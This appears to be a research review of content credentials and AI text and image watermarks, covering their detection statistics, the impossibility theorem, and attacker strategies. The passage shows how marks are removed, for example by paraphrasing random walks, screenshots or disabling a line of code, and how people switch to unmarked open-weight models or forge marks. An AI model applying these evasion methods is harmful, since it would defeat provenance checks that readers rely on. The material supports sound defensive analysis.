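# How much protection opt-in provenance and watermarking give when attackers can use other generators

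## What content credentials and watermarks assert, and the attackers they face

An opt-in provenance scheme records where content came from, but it works only for those who choose, or are required, to take part. The two most important kinds for AI-generated material are content credentials and watermarks. A content credential is a signed note stored with a file that records who or what made the file and how it has changed since. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in an image's pixels or a text's word choices, that a detector with the right key can find. Some camera makers and photo-editing programs write credentials, and several large AI developers use both credentials and watermarks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output.

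Watermarks and content credentials both depend on cooperation. A participating generator is an AI system whose maker attaches a watermark, a credential or both to its output. A non-participating generator produces output with no such mark, either because nobody built one in or because the user turned it off. Coverage is the share of a given kind of content that comes from participating generators. Someone who means to deceive can use a non-participating generator, often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. They can also ignore the marks and pose as a trusted source, using a web address or account name that resembles the real one. How much protection remains depends on who the attacker is and what they want, and judging that requires knowing fairly exactly what a mark indicates.

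### How a content credential works

The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation with more than 300 members. In its technical specification for the format, C2PA (2026) describes the intended adoption as "global" and "opt-in".

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports content credentials, the camera's software builds a record called a manifest, which has three parts. The assertions are statements about the picture, including details of the camera, a thumbnail, a list of actions such as "created", and perhaps a location. The claim is a short structure that lists and links those assertions. The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim. The camera then writes the manifest into the JPEG file.

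One of the assertions ties the manifest to this photograph alone. The camera runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length and gives a completely different string if even one pixel changes. The camera stores this string in the manifest. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires one in every standard manifest. Anyone can later recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. The two won't match, and the check will fail, if somebody has painted a bystander out of the picture or moved the manifest to another photograph.

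A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the picture, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. The camera therefore signs the claim with a private key. The claim refers to the assertions in such a way that changing any of them invalidates the signature, and a forger can't make a new signature without the key. The signature comes with a certificate, in the same X.509 format that websites use for secure connections, in which a certificate authority identifies the key's owner.

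Anyone can generate a key and write themselves a certificate, so a checking program needs a list of authorities to trust. C2PA (2025) explains that it keeps its own list instead of using the web browsers' one because provenance has different requirements for who may issue credentials. Checking programs can add other lists, and users can keep a private list of signers they trust. The same file can therefore be trusted in one program and valid but not trusted in another.

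The specification distinguishes manifests that are well-formed (they follow the rules of the format), valid (the signature also holds) and trusted (the signer is also on a list the program accepts). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), for organisations that want to adopt the standard, simplifies these categories into the results an ordinary user of a checking tool will see. There are four results, counting a failed check.

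| Result | What the program found | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Hash and signature match, and the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the list | Whether the signer's statements are true |
| Valid | Hash and signature match, but the signer is not on the list | That, and who the signer really is |
| Invalid | The hash or signature does not match, or the certificate has lapsed or the authority has revoked it | Whether somebody tampered with the file or a program merely re-saved it |
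| None found | No manifest | Everything |

Most people will never open a checking tool, so C2PA recommends four levels of display in its advice to designers. The first is a small icon on the picture that shows that a credential exists and whether it passed. Clicking or tapping the icon opens the second, a short summary of who signed, when, and how the content began. The third is the full edit history, and the fourth is a forensic view for journalists and lawyers. In an earlier version of this advice, C2PA gives sites the option of showing a changed icon when the credential is broken. A picture with no credential gets no icon and looks like any ordinary picture on the page.

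The "trusted" result applies only to the signer's identity. C2PA states explicitly that a credential does not indicate whether the recorded history is true. A signing camera pointed at a poster will produce a valid credential for the photograph, whatever the poster shows. The signature typically identifies a camera or an editing program rather than a person or a newspaper, because C2PA's list covers authorities that certify hardware and software. A photographer or publisher can add a verified name through assertions that a separate working group designs, but C2PA does not require it.

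Files also change after signing. An editing program that supports the format adds a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it as an "ingredient", so the file retains its earlier history. An AI generator that supports the format records that the file is new, adds an assertion that AI made it, and may list the prompt as an ingredient. Programs that do not support the format tend to lose or break the manifest. Social platforms tend to do the same when they resize and re-encode uploads, and C2PA says credentials are routinely removed or corrupted this way. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it is a new file.

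C2PA's proposed remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it again through the content itself. The lookup key can be an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a value computed from the picture that stays nearly the same after resizing. C2PA calls the result a durable content credential. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA wants a person to review any matches. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an outside critique and the short version of a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

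### Watermarks in images

An image watermark survives a screenshot because it sits in the pixels. The embedding program changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern set by a secret key. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, describe detection as a statistical test of whether the image carries the mark. In the version they use, the detector reduces the image to a list of about a hundred numbers, treats the list as a direction in space, and measures the angle between it and a secret direction. An unmarked image's direction is essentially random, so the designer can calculate the chance that it falls close to the secret one and choose a cut-off accordingly. Gesny and Giboulot set theirs so that about one unmarked image in a million would be wrongly detected as marked.

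Detecting this kind of watermark gives only a yes-or-no result. Other watermarks carry a short message, such as the identifier of a stored manifest. Both kinds hold too little data for a file's full history, which has to be stored elsewhere.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark's signal has to go into the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…" "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and a random number determines which one the model writes. Text watermarks use choices like this one, where readers will not care which word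 they get.

The best-known design is the green-list method, which *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) credits to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). Before each token, the program feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a pseudorandom generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token and samples as usual. Suppose γ is 0.25 and, at some step, the green tokens together hold a quarter of the probability. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to their scores doubles their odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises their share from 25% to 40%. The split changes at each token, so no particular word becomes conspicuously common.

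The detector needs the key but, in this basic design, not the model. It recomputes the split at every position and counts how many tokens came out green. Call the length of the text T and the count G. Somebody who wrote without the key would hit the green list by luck, with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)), just as with a biased coin. The test statistic measures how far the count lies above luck, in standard deviations:

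z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, a long paragraph, would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30/6.12, or about 4.9. Under the usual normal approximation, roughly one in two million unmarked passages would score that high. If wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked passages is acceptable, the threshold could be lowered to a z of about 2.3, or 65 green tokens.

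The formula also shows that the method is weaker on short or reworded text. If the green share stays at 40% but the passage is cut from 200 tokens to 50, z falls to about 2.4. It falls to the same value if the passage keeps all 200 tokens but somebody without the key rewords half of them, because the green share in the reworded half returns to the level expected by chance and the total green count falls to about 65.

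Predictable text is also hard to watermark. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow. If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9% and it happens to be red, doubling the odds of the green words raises their probability only from 0.1% to 0.2%, which barely strengthens the watermark. Computer code contains many words this predictable.

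The green list distorts the model's output slightly by making some words more likely than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini products, can avoid this. At each step it draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, so a likely token may appear more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom score, called a g-value, for each candidate, and a knockout tournament selects the output token. With four candidates, the higher scorer in each of two pairs advances to a final, and the winner becomes the output. More rounds make the signal stronger. Because the candidates come from the model's own distribution and the scores favour different words in different contexts, such as "grey" in one and "overcast" in the next, a single response has the same statistics as an unmarked one in the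 setting that the designers call non-distortionary. The detector recomputes the g-values and averages them, and marked text has a higher average than chance would produce.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and the strong reaction led outsiders to measure it. Nobody outside the company could test the deployed system, so Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 ordinary questions. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens on both models, and 56% on one and 59% on the other at 400 tokens (a measure usually written TPR at 1% FPR). On code it did barely better than chance. Nobody had tried to disguise the text in these tests. The researchers used the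 simplest detector rather than the trained one also included in the reference software, so a company's own detector may well do better. Still, the z of 4.9 above is a favourable case.

The software that schools use to guess whether an essay is machine-made works differently from content credentials and watermarks. It has no key and looks for phrases that models overuse. Its accuracy depends on how much machine prose differs from human prose in general.

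### What a missing mark means

A valid content credential is a statement by its signer. A valid watermark is a narrow statement by whoever holds the key and runs the generator that the passage was probably generated with that key. Anthropic says its key can show whether Claude probably wrote part of a text, but not that a human or another company's model wrote it, even if that model has its own watermark. Two years earlier, *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) had made the general point that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark.

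A missing mark shows only that the detector found nothing it recognises, and does not certify the content as real or fake. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a missing mark does not show that AI played no part, and it lists reasons why even Claude's own output may lack one: the model predates the watermark, the passage is short, somebody paraphrased or translated it, or a file lost its metadata in conversion. Content that Claude never touched also lacks its mark, including a photograph from an older camera, a scanned handwritten letter, or an image from a non-participating generator.

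A mark is evidence about participating sources. How much anyone can infer from a missing mark depends on how many sources participate and which ones attackers use, and the file contains neither fact. C2PA gives two explanations for a result of "none found", that the maker did not use a conforming tool or that the credential was lost in handling, and both are usually innocent. Its guidance then, a little awkwardly, advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, as though the two were alike, although an invalid credential at least shows that something happened to a signed file.

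The presence of a mark can also mislead in smaller ways. If a person writes an essay and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation and the text carries the watermark, though the ideas are the person's.

### Marking at the service and marking in the weights

Whether a generator participates depends partly on who runs it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues divide a hosted language model into layers and ask who controls each in *From Models to Services* (2026). When people use a model through a public interface, the provider controls the model, the program that runs it and the gateway in front of it. The customer sends a prompt and gets back text. When the model runs in the customer's own environment, the customer controls those layers or can at least gain access to them.

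The watermarks described so far are almost all part of the program that runs the model. The green list and the tournament both act when a token is drawn, after the model has finished its computation. A provider that hosts the model can therefore mark all the text it generates. Anthropic does this for supported models across its own products and those of its cloud partners, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic warns on its help page that text from several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two similar settings. Those settings control the random draw, which is the step where the watermark is applied.

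Users of an open-weight model download its weights and run the program that picks the tokens on their own machines, so they can choose whether to add a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues generated both watermarked and unwatermarked versions of the same answers on open-weight models for their experiment. Image watermarks are often added in a single step after the picture is finished. *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), an article by Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta for the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that disabling a single line of source code switched off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, then perhaps the most popular image model. Gesny and Giboulot likewise write that watermarks added after generation suit models behind an interface but cannot be relied on once people run the model themselves.

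This problem is worse for content credentials, because signing requires a private key. If the maker of an open-weight model included its key in the download, every user could sign anything in the maker's name, so signing has to happen in a hosted service or an application that can keep the key secret.

A developer can instead put the mark in the weights, by training the model so that its ordinary output carries the pattern whatever program the user runs it with. There is then no line of code to delete, but the user can still train the model further. Klyman and DiResta wrote in 2024 that no known technique was guaranteed to survive such training, although researchers had shown marks in the weights of text models that withstood some editing of the output. Marking the weights of new models also doesn't affect unmarked models already in circulation, since nobody can recall a file that thousands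 of people have copied.

### Six situations

Attackers have quite different goals, and a scheme that stops one attacker may be irrelevant to another. It helps to distinguish six situations, illustrated here with invented examples.

The simplest case is ordinary use, where someone uses a tool that marks its output and doesn't try to hide where the output came from. For example, an estate agent who has never heard of watermarks asks a commercial image service to add furniture to a photo of an empty living room, then posts the result with the listing. It is still ordinary use if the listings site strips the credential when it resizes the picture, because nobody meant to conceal anything.

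Removal means taking the mark or credential off content that had one. A campaign volunteer uses the same commercial service to make a picture of a rival candidate asleep at a meeting. He takes a screenshot, which gets rid of the credential, and then runs the picture through a program that adds noise and redraws it, in the hope of getting rid of the watermark too. (There is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can always remove a watermark that leaves quality intact.)

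In switching, the attacker moves from a generator that marks its output to one that does not. For example, a man who files false refund claims for broken crockery might hear that the shop checks for watermarks, then make his photographs on his own computer with an open-weight model that adds no watermark. Turning off the watermark in an open-weight model before generating also counts as switching, because the picture never carries a mark that the attacker would have to remove.

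Forgery is giving content a valid-looking mark or credential that states something false. Someone who steals a signing key from a camera can make a synthetic picture pass for a photograph. Making real footage pass for synthetic may be just as useful. For example, if a bystander films a police officer hitting a man in the street, a friend of the officer can add an AI company's watermark to a copy of the video and spread it, so that anyone who checks the copy will conclude the beating never took place.

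An attacker can imitate a publisher without tampering with its signatures. Suppose a local newspaper, the Northfield Courier, signs all its photographs. A fraudster registers a web address that adds "-news" to the paper's name, copies the layout, and publishes a story that the town's savings bank is about to fail. He could instead have used a homograph attack, replacing one letter of the name with a near-identical character from another alphabet. His pictures have either no credentials or valid credentials from his own tool. Readers of the fake site never see the Courier's signature.

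In the last situation, the abuse causes harm without deceiving anyone. For example, a man uses an app to make fake nudes from photographs of his former partner, labels them as AI-made, and sends them to her colleagues. Her colleagues know the pictures are fake, but she still has to work with people who have seen them.

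## What theory says about a missing mark and an attacker who can switch tools

### How much a missing mark changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a reader can infer from a missing mark. Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 1,000 pictures, of which 500 are AI-made. Participating generators produced 90% of the AI pictures, and the detector finds the mark in 90% of those, which makes 405 marked pictures (500 × 0.9 × 0.9). The other 95 AI pictures are unmarked, as are the 500 genuine photographs, so 95 of the 595 unmarked pictures, or 16%, are AI-made. In this example a missing mark is useful evidence, because it lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 16%.

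In general, let p be the share of items that are AI-made before anyone checks (the prior), c the coverage, and r the detection rate, meaning the share of marked items in which the detector finds the mark. Ignoring false alarms,

P(AI | no mark) = p(1 − cr) / (p(1 − cr) + 1 − p)

The answer is very different if attackers have switched to other generators. Suppose all 500 AI pictures are attempts to fool the newspaper, and only 10% came from participating generators because most of their makers knew to avoid those. With c = 0.1 and the same detector, the formula gives a 48% chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated. The desk started at 50%, so it has learned almost nothing from the missing mark.

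When coverage is low, a better detector would help little. With coverage c and detection rate r, a missing mark multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 1 − cr, and even a perfect detector can't bring that factor below 1 − c. At c = 0.1, perfect detection would lower the probability that an unmarked item is AI-made from 47.6% to 47.4%. A poor detector, however, reduces the benefit of high coverage. Nemecek and colleagues' test detector caught 56% of marked 400-token passages on one model. At that rate, a missing mark would lower a 50% starting probability only to 33%, even with 90% coverage.

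Real collections of pictures include both harmless and deceptive AI use. To use invented numbers again, a collection of 10,000 might contain 5,000 photographs, 4,900 harmless AI pictures with 90% coverage, and 100 deceptive AI pictures with 10% coverage. A detector that catches 90% of marks removes 3,969 of the harmless AI pictures but only 9 of the deceptive ones. Of the 6,022 pictures left, 17% are AI-made, down from 50%. But the deceptive share rises from 1% to 1.5%, because the detector removed mostly harmless pictures. It would therefore be a mistake to take "probably not AI" to mean "probably safe".

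When the credentials are on genuine photographs instead, a missing one is evidence that a picture is AI-made. Suppose a share g of genuine photographs reaches the desk with a valid camera credential, and no AI picture does. With p = 0.5, a missing credential raises the chance that a picture is AI-made to 91% if g is 0.9, but only to 53% if g is 0.1. Attackers can't lower g by changing generators, as they can with c, because g depends on what honest photographers and platforms do. But g has to be high before a missing credential is strong evidence.

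### What a scheme can cost an attacker

A simple model illustrates how much trouble marking can cause an attacker who is free to switch tools. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result.

An attacker who stays with a participating generator faces an expected loss from detection, L. This is the probability that somebody checks, finds the mark and acts on it, multiplied by what the attacker then loses. Switching has a cost S, which includes worse output, the time needed to set up the new tool and any difference in price. A sensible attacker switches when L exceeds S. The scheme can therefore cost him at most the smaller of L and S, however good the detector is. (If he can remove the mark for less than either, the cost of removal becomes the cap.)

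A man who files 20 false refund claims for broken crockery, each worth $60, loses $600 if the shop detects the mark in half of his pictures. The table shows what happens as open-weight models improve.

| Open-weight models | Cost of switching | Cost to him if the shop detects half the marked pictures | Cost to him if it detects all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude: 10 claims fail because the pictures look wrong, plus $200 for setup and computing | $800 | $600 | $800 |
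| Better: 3 claims fail, plus $120 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Nearly as good as the marked service: no claims fail, plus $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Perfecting the detector costs the attacker another $200 in the top row and nothing more in the other two. The scheme doesn't stop him in any row, because his claims are worth $1,200. To deter him, L and S would both have to exceed what he stands to gain.

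The burden of switching also varies a lot between people. Setup is mostly done once, so a gang that files thousands of claims hardly notices it, while a teenager who wants one fake picture for a joke may not bother. Someone who has never heard of watermarks won't weigh switching, so the scheme works on them as designed. Developers could raise S by marking the weights of new open models, if such marks survive further training, but only up to the burden of using the best unmarked model already in circulation.

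Several published models deal with related problems. In *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), a sender may lie, and a detector is more likely to raise an alarm for lies than for honest messages. Neither player controls these probabilities. That assumption fails when the attacker can switch to a generator whose output is no more likely to raise an alarm than honest content. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025), an owner puts a mark in a model to prove ownership, and the attacker tries to remove it by pruning the model, training it further or copying its behaviour into another one. Removal makes sense for a thief who wants that particular model, but someone faking a photo of a broken plate to claim a refund can use any generator that makes a convincing one.

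Economists' models tend to focus on people other than attackers. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) derives the best strength for a watermark meant to keep synthetic text out of training data. In its model, how detectable the text is depends on the strength the planner chooses. *AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation* (2025) models creators who compete on a platform, and finds that marking AI content can help skilled creators stay in business when human effort is moderately expensive.

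Providers also have to consider that their own customers may switch. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that if users can move to a competitor that doesn't watermark, a provider may bear the expense and loss of quality without receiving the full social benefit, since whoever pays to mark content may not be the one who gains from checking it. *Position* (2025), a paper on incentives for adoption, likewise argues that text watermarks used only against misuse give developers a modest incentive and can push users towards unmarked models. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), firms are reluctant to act alone and have reason to do the minimum.

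Incentives are better in some markets. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts that business customers who want evidence of how an AI service performs will eventually get it. It also predicts that social media companies that run their own generators will welcome watermarks, as will the many users who mostly read and watch. Students who use AI for homework and people who generate songs for streaming sites are a harder case, because these paying customers may prefer that nobody can tell they used AI.

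Evidence on ordinary customers is limited. *When AI content gets a label, does it lose its value?* (David, 2026) reports that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions after Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text, but Anthropic saw no significant rise in cancellations. L is probably close to zero for most subscribers, so even a small S keeps them from switching. People who mean to deceive could all have cancelled without causing a significant rise.

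### The impossibility theorem

An attacker who can't switch to another generator, perhaps because no unmarked model is good enough, has to remove the mark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can always do this without making the content noticeably worse, even if the watermark's key and detector are secret. This rules out what the paper calls strong watermarks, which no such attacker could remove this way. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words.

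It starts from the fact that an attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the original. A student cheating on an essay, for example, needs an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if its arguments are quite different. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a quality function Q(x, y), which scores an output y between 0 and 1 as a response to a prompt x. An attacker given a marked output y succeeds by returning some y′ that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

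They also define the detector's false-positive rate, ε_pos. For any fixed prompt and output, the probability that the detector flags the output under a randomly drawn key must be at most ε_pos. Because the randomness is in the key, the definition requires no assumptions about how people write.

The attacker needs two tools, which the paper calls oracles. A quality oracle computes Q, so the attacker can check his own work. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words or repainting a small patch of a picture, and with probability at least ε_pert the result is no worse than before. The theorem also assumes that a series of small changes can turn any sufficiently good response to the prompt into any other, with every response along the way also good enough (irreducibility), and that a random walk among these responses doesn't fall into a fixed cycle (aperiodicity).

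Starting from the marked response, the attacker repeatedly makes a small random change, keeping the result if it passes the quality oracle's check and trying again if it doesn't. After enough steps, the response is practically independent of the marked one, just as the order of a deck of cards after enough shuffles is practically independent of its starting order. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. Since the changes don't depend on the key, the final response is also practically independent of the key. The definition of ε_pos therefore applies, and the detector will flag the response with probability at most about ε_pos.

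In the simpler form of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate. The number of changes needed is proportional to t_max/ε_pert, where t_max is the longest mixing time over all models and prompts and ε_pert is the probability that a change preserves quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. The probability is halved because this version assumes a connected map only for responses of at least median quality. A longer version gets arbitrarily close to 1 − ε_pos, the highest success probability an attacker without the key can achieve.

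Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle with the rule of thumb that checking a response is easier than producing one. An attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the responses. They defend the perturbation oracle by arguing that watermarking itself needs a large set of good responses from which the key can select. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the attacker can't replace it with another good one, but it can't be watermarked either.

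They also think that better models will favour the attacker. In their thought experiment, a user asks a very capable model for a good essay whose hash meets an arbitrary numerical condition. The condition is so strict that only about one good essay satisfies it, which leaves a model that follows the instruction no freedom to embed a watermark. No model could follow such an instruction in 2023, and the actual attack does not depend on it.

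In a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues used a small open model to replace short spans of watermarked text written by Llama-2-7B. The average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. When the small model wrote whole passages, GPT-4 judged them much worse than the watermarked ones every time, so the attacker did not already have an equally good generator.

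### Replies to the theorem

The dispute is about the proof's assumptions rather than the proof itself. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions that mixing is fast and that automatic judges of quality are reliable, and concluded that neither holds in practice.

Nobody can compute the mixing time directly, because there are far too many possible texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two responses to the same prompt, changed one of them many times (up to 1,000 times for single words), and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B answered wrongly in 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got those 53 right. The researchers also had people compare 795 altered texts with the originals, then checked automatic judges against those verdicts. The best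 judge had an F1 score, which accounts for both wrong approvals and missed ones, of 77%, and errors of that size add up over hundreds of steps.

Overall, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and about 10% of the time after human reviewers excluded cases where the text had become worse.

They also question whether the map is connected. If a prompt asks for a story, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good responses, but changing one into the other in small steps would produce many muddled hybrids that a strict judge would reject. Good responses may therefore fall into separate groups that small changes cannot connect. This is a fair objection to Zhang and colleagues' defence, because a watermark requires many good responses but not short paths between them. Larger changes, or a judge that tolerates brief dips in quality, might connect the groups.

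But an attacker doesn't need to pass the mixing test. Full mixing guarantees that the watermark is gone, but a text can lose every trace of the key while keeping its plot and paragraph order. In the same experiments, rewriting one sentence at a time defeated one of the three watermarks in about 49% of cases, even after human review. The study used only ten annotators and quality judges from 2024 and early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could make such attacks workable. Their results are good evidence that this attack was slow and clumsy when they tried it, but much weaker evidence that removal will stay hard. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, similarly take the theorem to mean that designers can't assume universal resistance to removal, but that deployed watermarks may still be useful.

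Another limit requires no quality oracle. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Watermarks in the Sand*, covers watermarks that hide a secret string of symbols in the content. If an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of q symbols, a share 1 − 1/q of them will change on average. For a string of bits, that is half. The resulting string is random and unrelated to the key, so a detector that flagged it would also have to flag random unmarked content. The paper proves that no scheme of this type can survive independent changes to more than that share of symbols, and it constructs schemes that survive any smaller share. The limit matters in practice for at least one leading image watermark, because cropping and resizing a picture scrambled about half of the hidden bits.

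### Why switching needs no theorem

All of these results concern an attacker who starts with marked content. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that the problem is only interesting if the attacker's own tools are much weaker than the watermarked model. Otherwise he could ignore the marked response and generate a new one with his own tools.

A non-participating generator has no access to the key, so its output is independent of the key, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos. Switching to such a generator therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε_pos, without a quality oracle, a perturbation oracle or any wait for mixing. The limit on false positives protects the switcher as well as honest writers, so reducing the false positive rate from 1% to one in a million raises the switcher's chance of passing from 99% to 99.9999%. This independence may fail if the unmarked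 model learned from the marked model's output and reproduces some of it.

According to Zhang and colleagues in *Watermarks in the Sand*, an earlier impossibility claim, from *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023), assumes an attacker who has unlimited time and can sample from the original model without its watermark. This assumption is odd, because an attacker who can sample this way has no watermark to remove. Users of open-weight models can do so at any time.

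The way researchers often set up the test makes this group of people easy to overlook. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, has the detector choose between two hypotheses, that a human wrote the text or that a watermarked model did. Text from an unmarked model fits neither, but it behaves like human text in the test, so the detector will classify it as human. Delbianco and colleagues define the alternatives more carefully, as text that carries a particular provider's watermark and text that does not. The second category includes human writing, other models' output and text that has lost its mark.

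Once an attacker has switched, the defender is left with detectors that look for differences between machine and human writing. Delbianco and colleagues cite a bound by Sadasivan and colleagues on how good any such detector can be. Let d be the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Pick one machine text and one human text at random. The probability that the detector gives the machine text the higher score (the measure usually called AUROC) is at most

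1/2 + d − d²/2

At d = 0.5 the ceiling is about 88%, and at d = 0.1 it is about 60%, not much better than a coin toss. The value of d shrinks as models write more like people.

### What theory does guarantee

The guarantees are much better for content that carries a mark. Researchers state them as three properties, each defined against a different opponent.

Soundness means that the detector almost never flags unmarked content. In Francati and colleagues' definition, for any fixed content the probability of a flag, over the random choice of key, must be negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. Practical detectors settle for a chosen rate. Delbianco and colleagues give a rule for a watermark in which each of n tokens contributes a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2 in unmarked text. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, flag the text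 only if its average score exceeds

1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 200 tokens and scores of 0 or 1, the rule requires at least 122 ones for a rate of 1% and at least 138 for a rate of one in a million. It holds for any writer and any subject, as long as the scores are independent.

Such low rates matter when almost everyone is honest. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector catches 81 of those (again assuming 90% coverage and 90% detection). At a false-positive rate of 1%, it will flag about 99 honest students, more than half of all those flagged. At a rate of one in a million, it will almost certainly flag no honest students, but the higher threshold will also miss more AI-written essays.

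Francati and colleagues call a watermark robust to a class of changes, such as altering at most a certain share of the symbols, if the detector almost never misses a marked output altered in one of those ways. This definition concerns weak watermarks, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Detecting the mark after such changes can require considerably longer text. In Delbianco and colleagues' model, the score of a token depends on that token and the h tokens before it, so replacing a random share δ of the tokens leaves only (1 − δ)^(h+1) of the signal. With h = 4, a common choice, replacing one token in ten leaves 59%. Because the evidence grows with the square of the signal, the text would have to be almost three times as long to provide equally strong evidence.

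Soundness covers only text written independently of the key. It doesn't cover a forger who studies thousands of marked outputs or tests his attempts on a public detector. Ruling him out requires unforgeability. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines unforgeability and robustness in one statement. An attacker may query the watermarked model as often as his resources allow, and then produces a text. Except with negligible probability, the text passes verification if and only if it is close to something the model gave him. The "if" direction is robustness, and the "only if" direction is unforgeability.

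Unforgeability and robustness conflict. An ordinary digital signature, like the one in a content credential, breaks if a single bit changes, which makes it unforgeable but leaves it with no robustness. Earlier unforgeable text watermarks had the same weakness. They signed one block of text and hid the signature in the word choices of the next block, so a small edit to the first block made the check fail.

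Lin and colleagues keep that layout but have the model sign a property-preserving hash of each block, a short value that lets a checker test whether another block is close enough to the original. The model signs the hash with an ordinary signature and hides both in the next block. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature, and tests the current text against the hash. To pass off a text that isn't close to the original, a forger would have to produce a signature on a new hash, which would break the signature scheme, or make the text pass the test against an old hash, which would break the hash. With a suitable hash, the checker can also reconstruct the original wording and see what somebody changed.

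The scheme measures closeness by counting substituted bits, so inserting one word near the start of a block can shift everything after it and count as a large change. Lin and colleagues accept that this leaves out many ways of removing a watermark. The model must also have enough freedom in word choice to hide the signatures, and the guarantee against forgery doesn't cover the last block of a text.

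The theory is less advanced for images. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a watermarking scheme can be checkable by anyone and forgeable by nobody if certain components exist. One is a function that maps pictures to nearby values if and only if they look alike. According to Lin and colleagues, the neural networks tested for this failed because it was easy to find different-looking pictures with nearby values. For text, Milis, Sander and colleagues write in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that no cryptographic construction is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

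Even a perfect scheme of this kind would only link content to a key, so it would not stop someone who imitates a publisher and signs with their own key.

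## Laboratory tests of watermarks in open-weight models, of removal and of forgery

Attackers can avoid watermarks by switching generators because some good generators leave no mark. If the developer of an open-weight model could build a mark into its weights, the model would still mark its output when run on someone else's computer, and an attacker who downloaded it would have to remove the mark first. Several research groups have tried this with text and images. The marks mostly work well until somebody trains the model further, which is a common reason for downloading an open-weight model.

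### How a mark gets into the weights

The green-list method and SynthID-Text add a watermark only when a program picks each token from the model's raw scores. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenMarkX* that anyone who has the weights can use a program that omits this step. A developer who still wants the text to be marked has to alter the weights so that the scores favour certain tokens.

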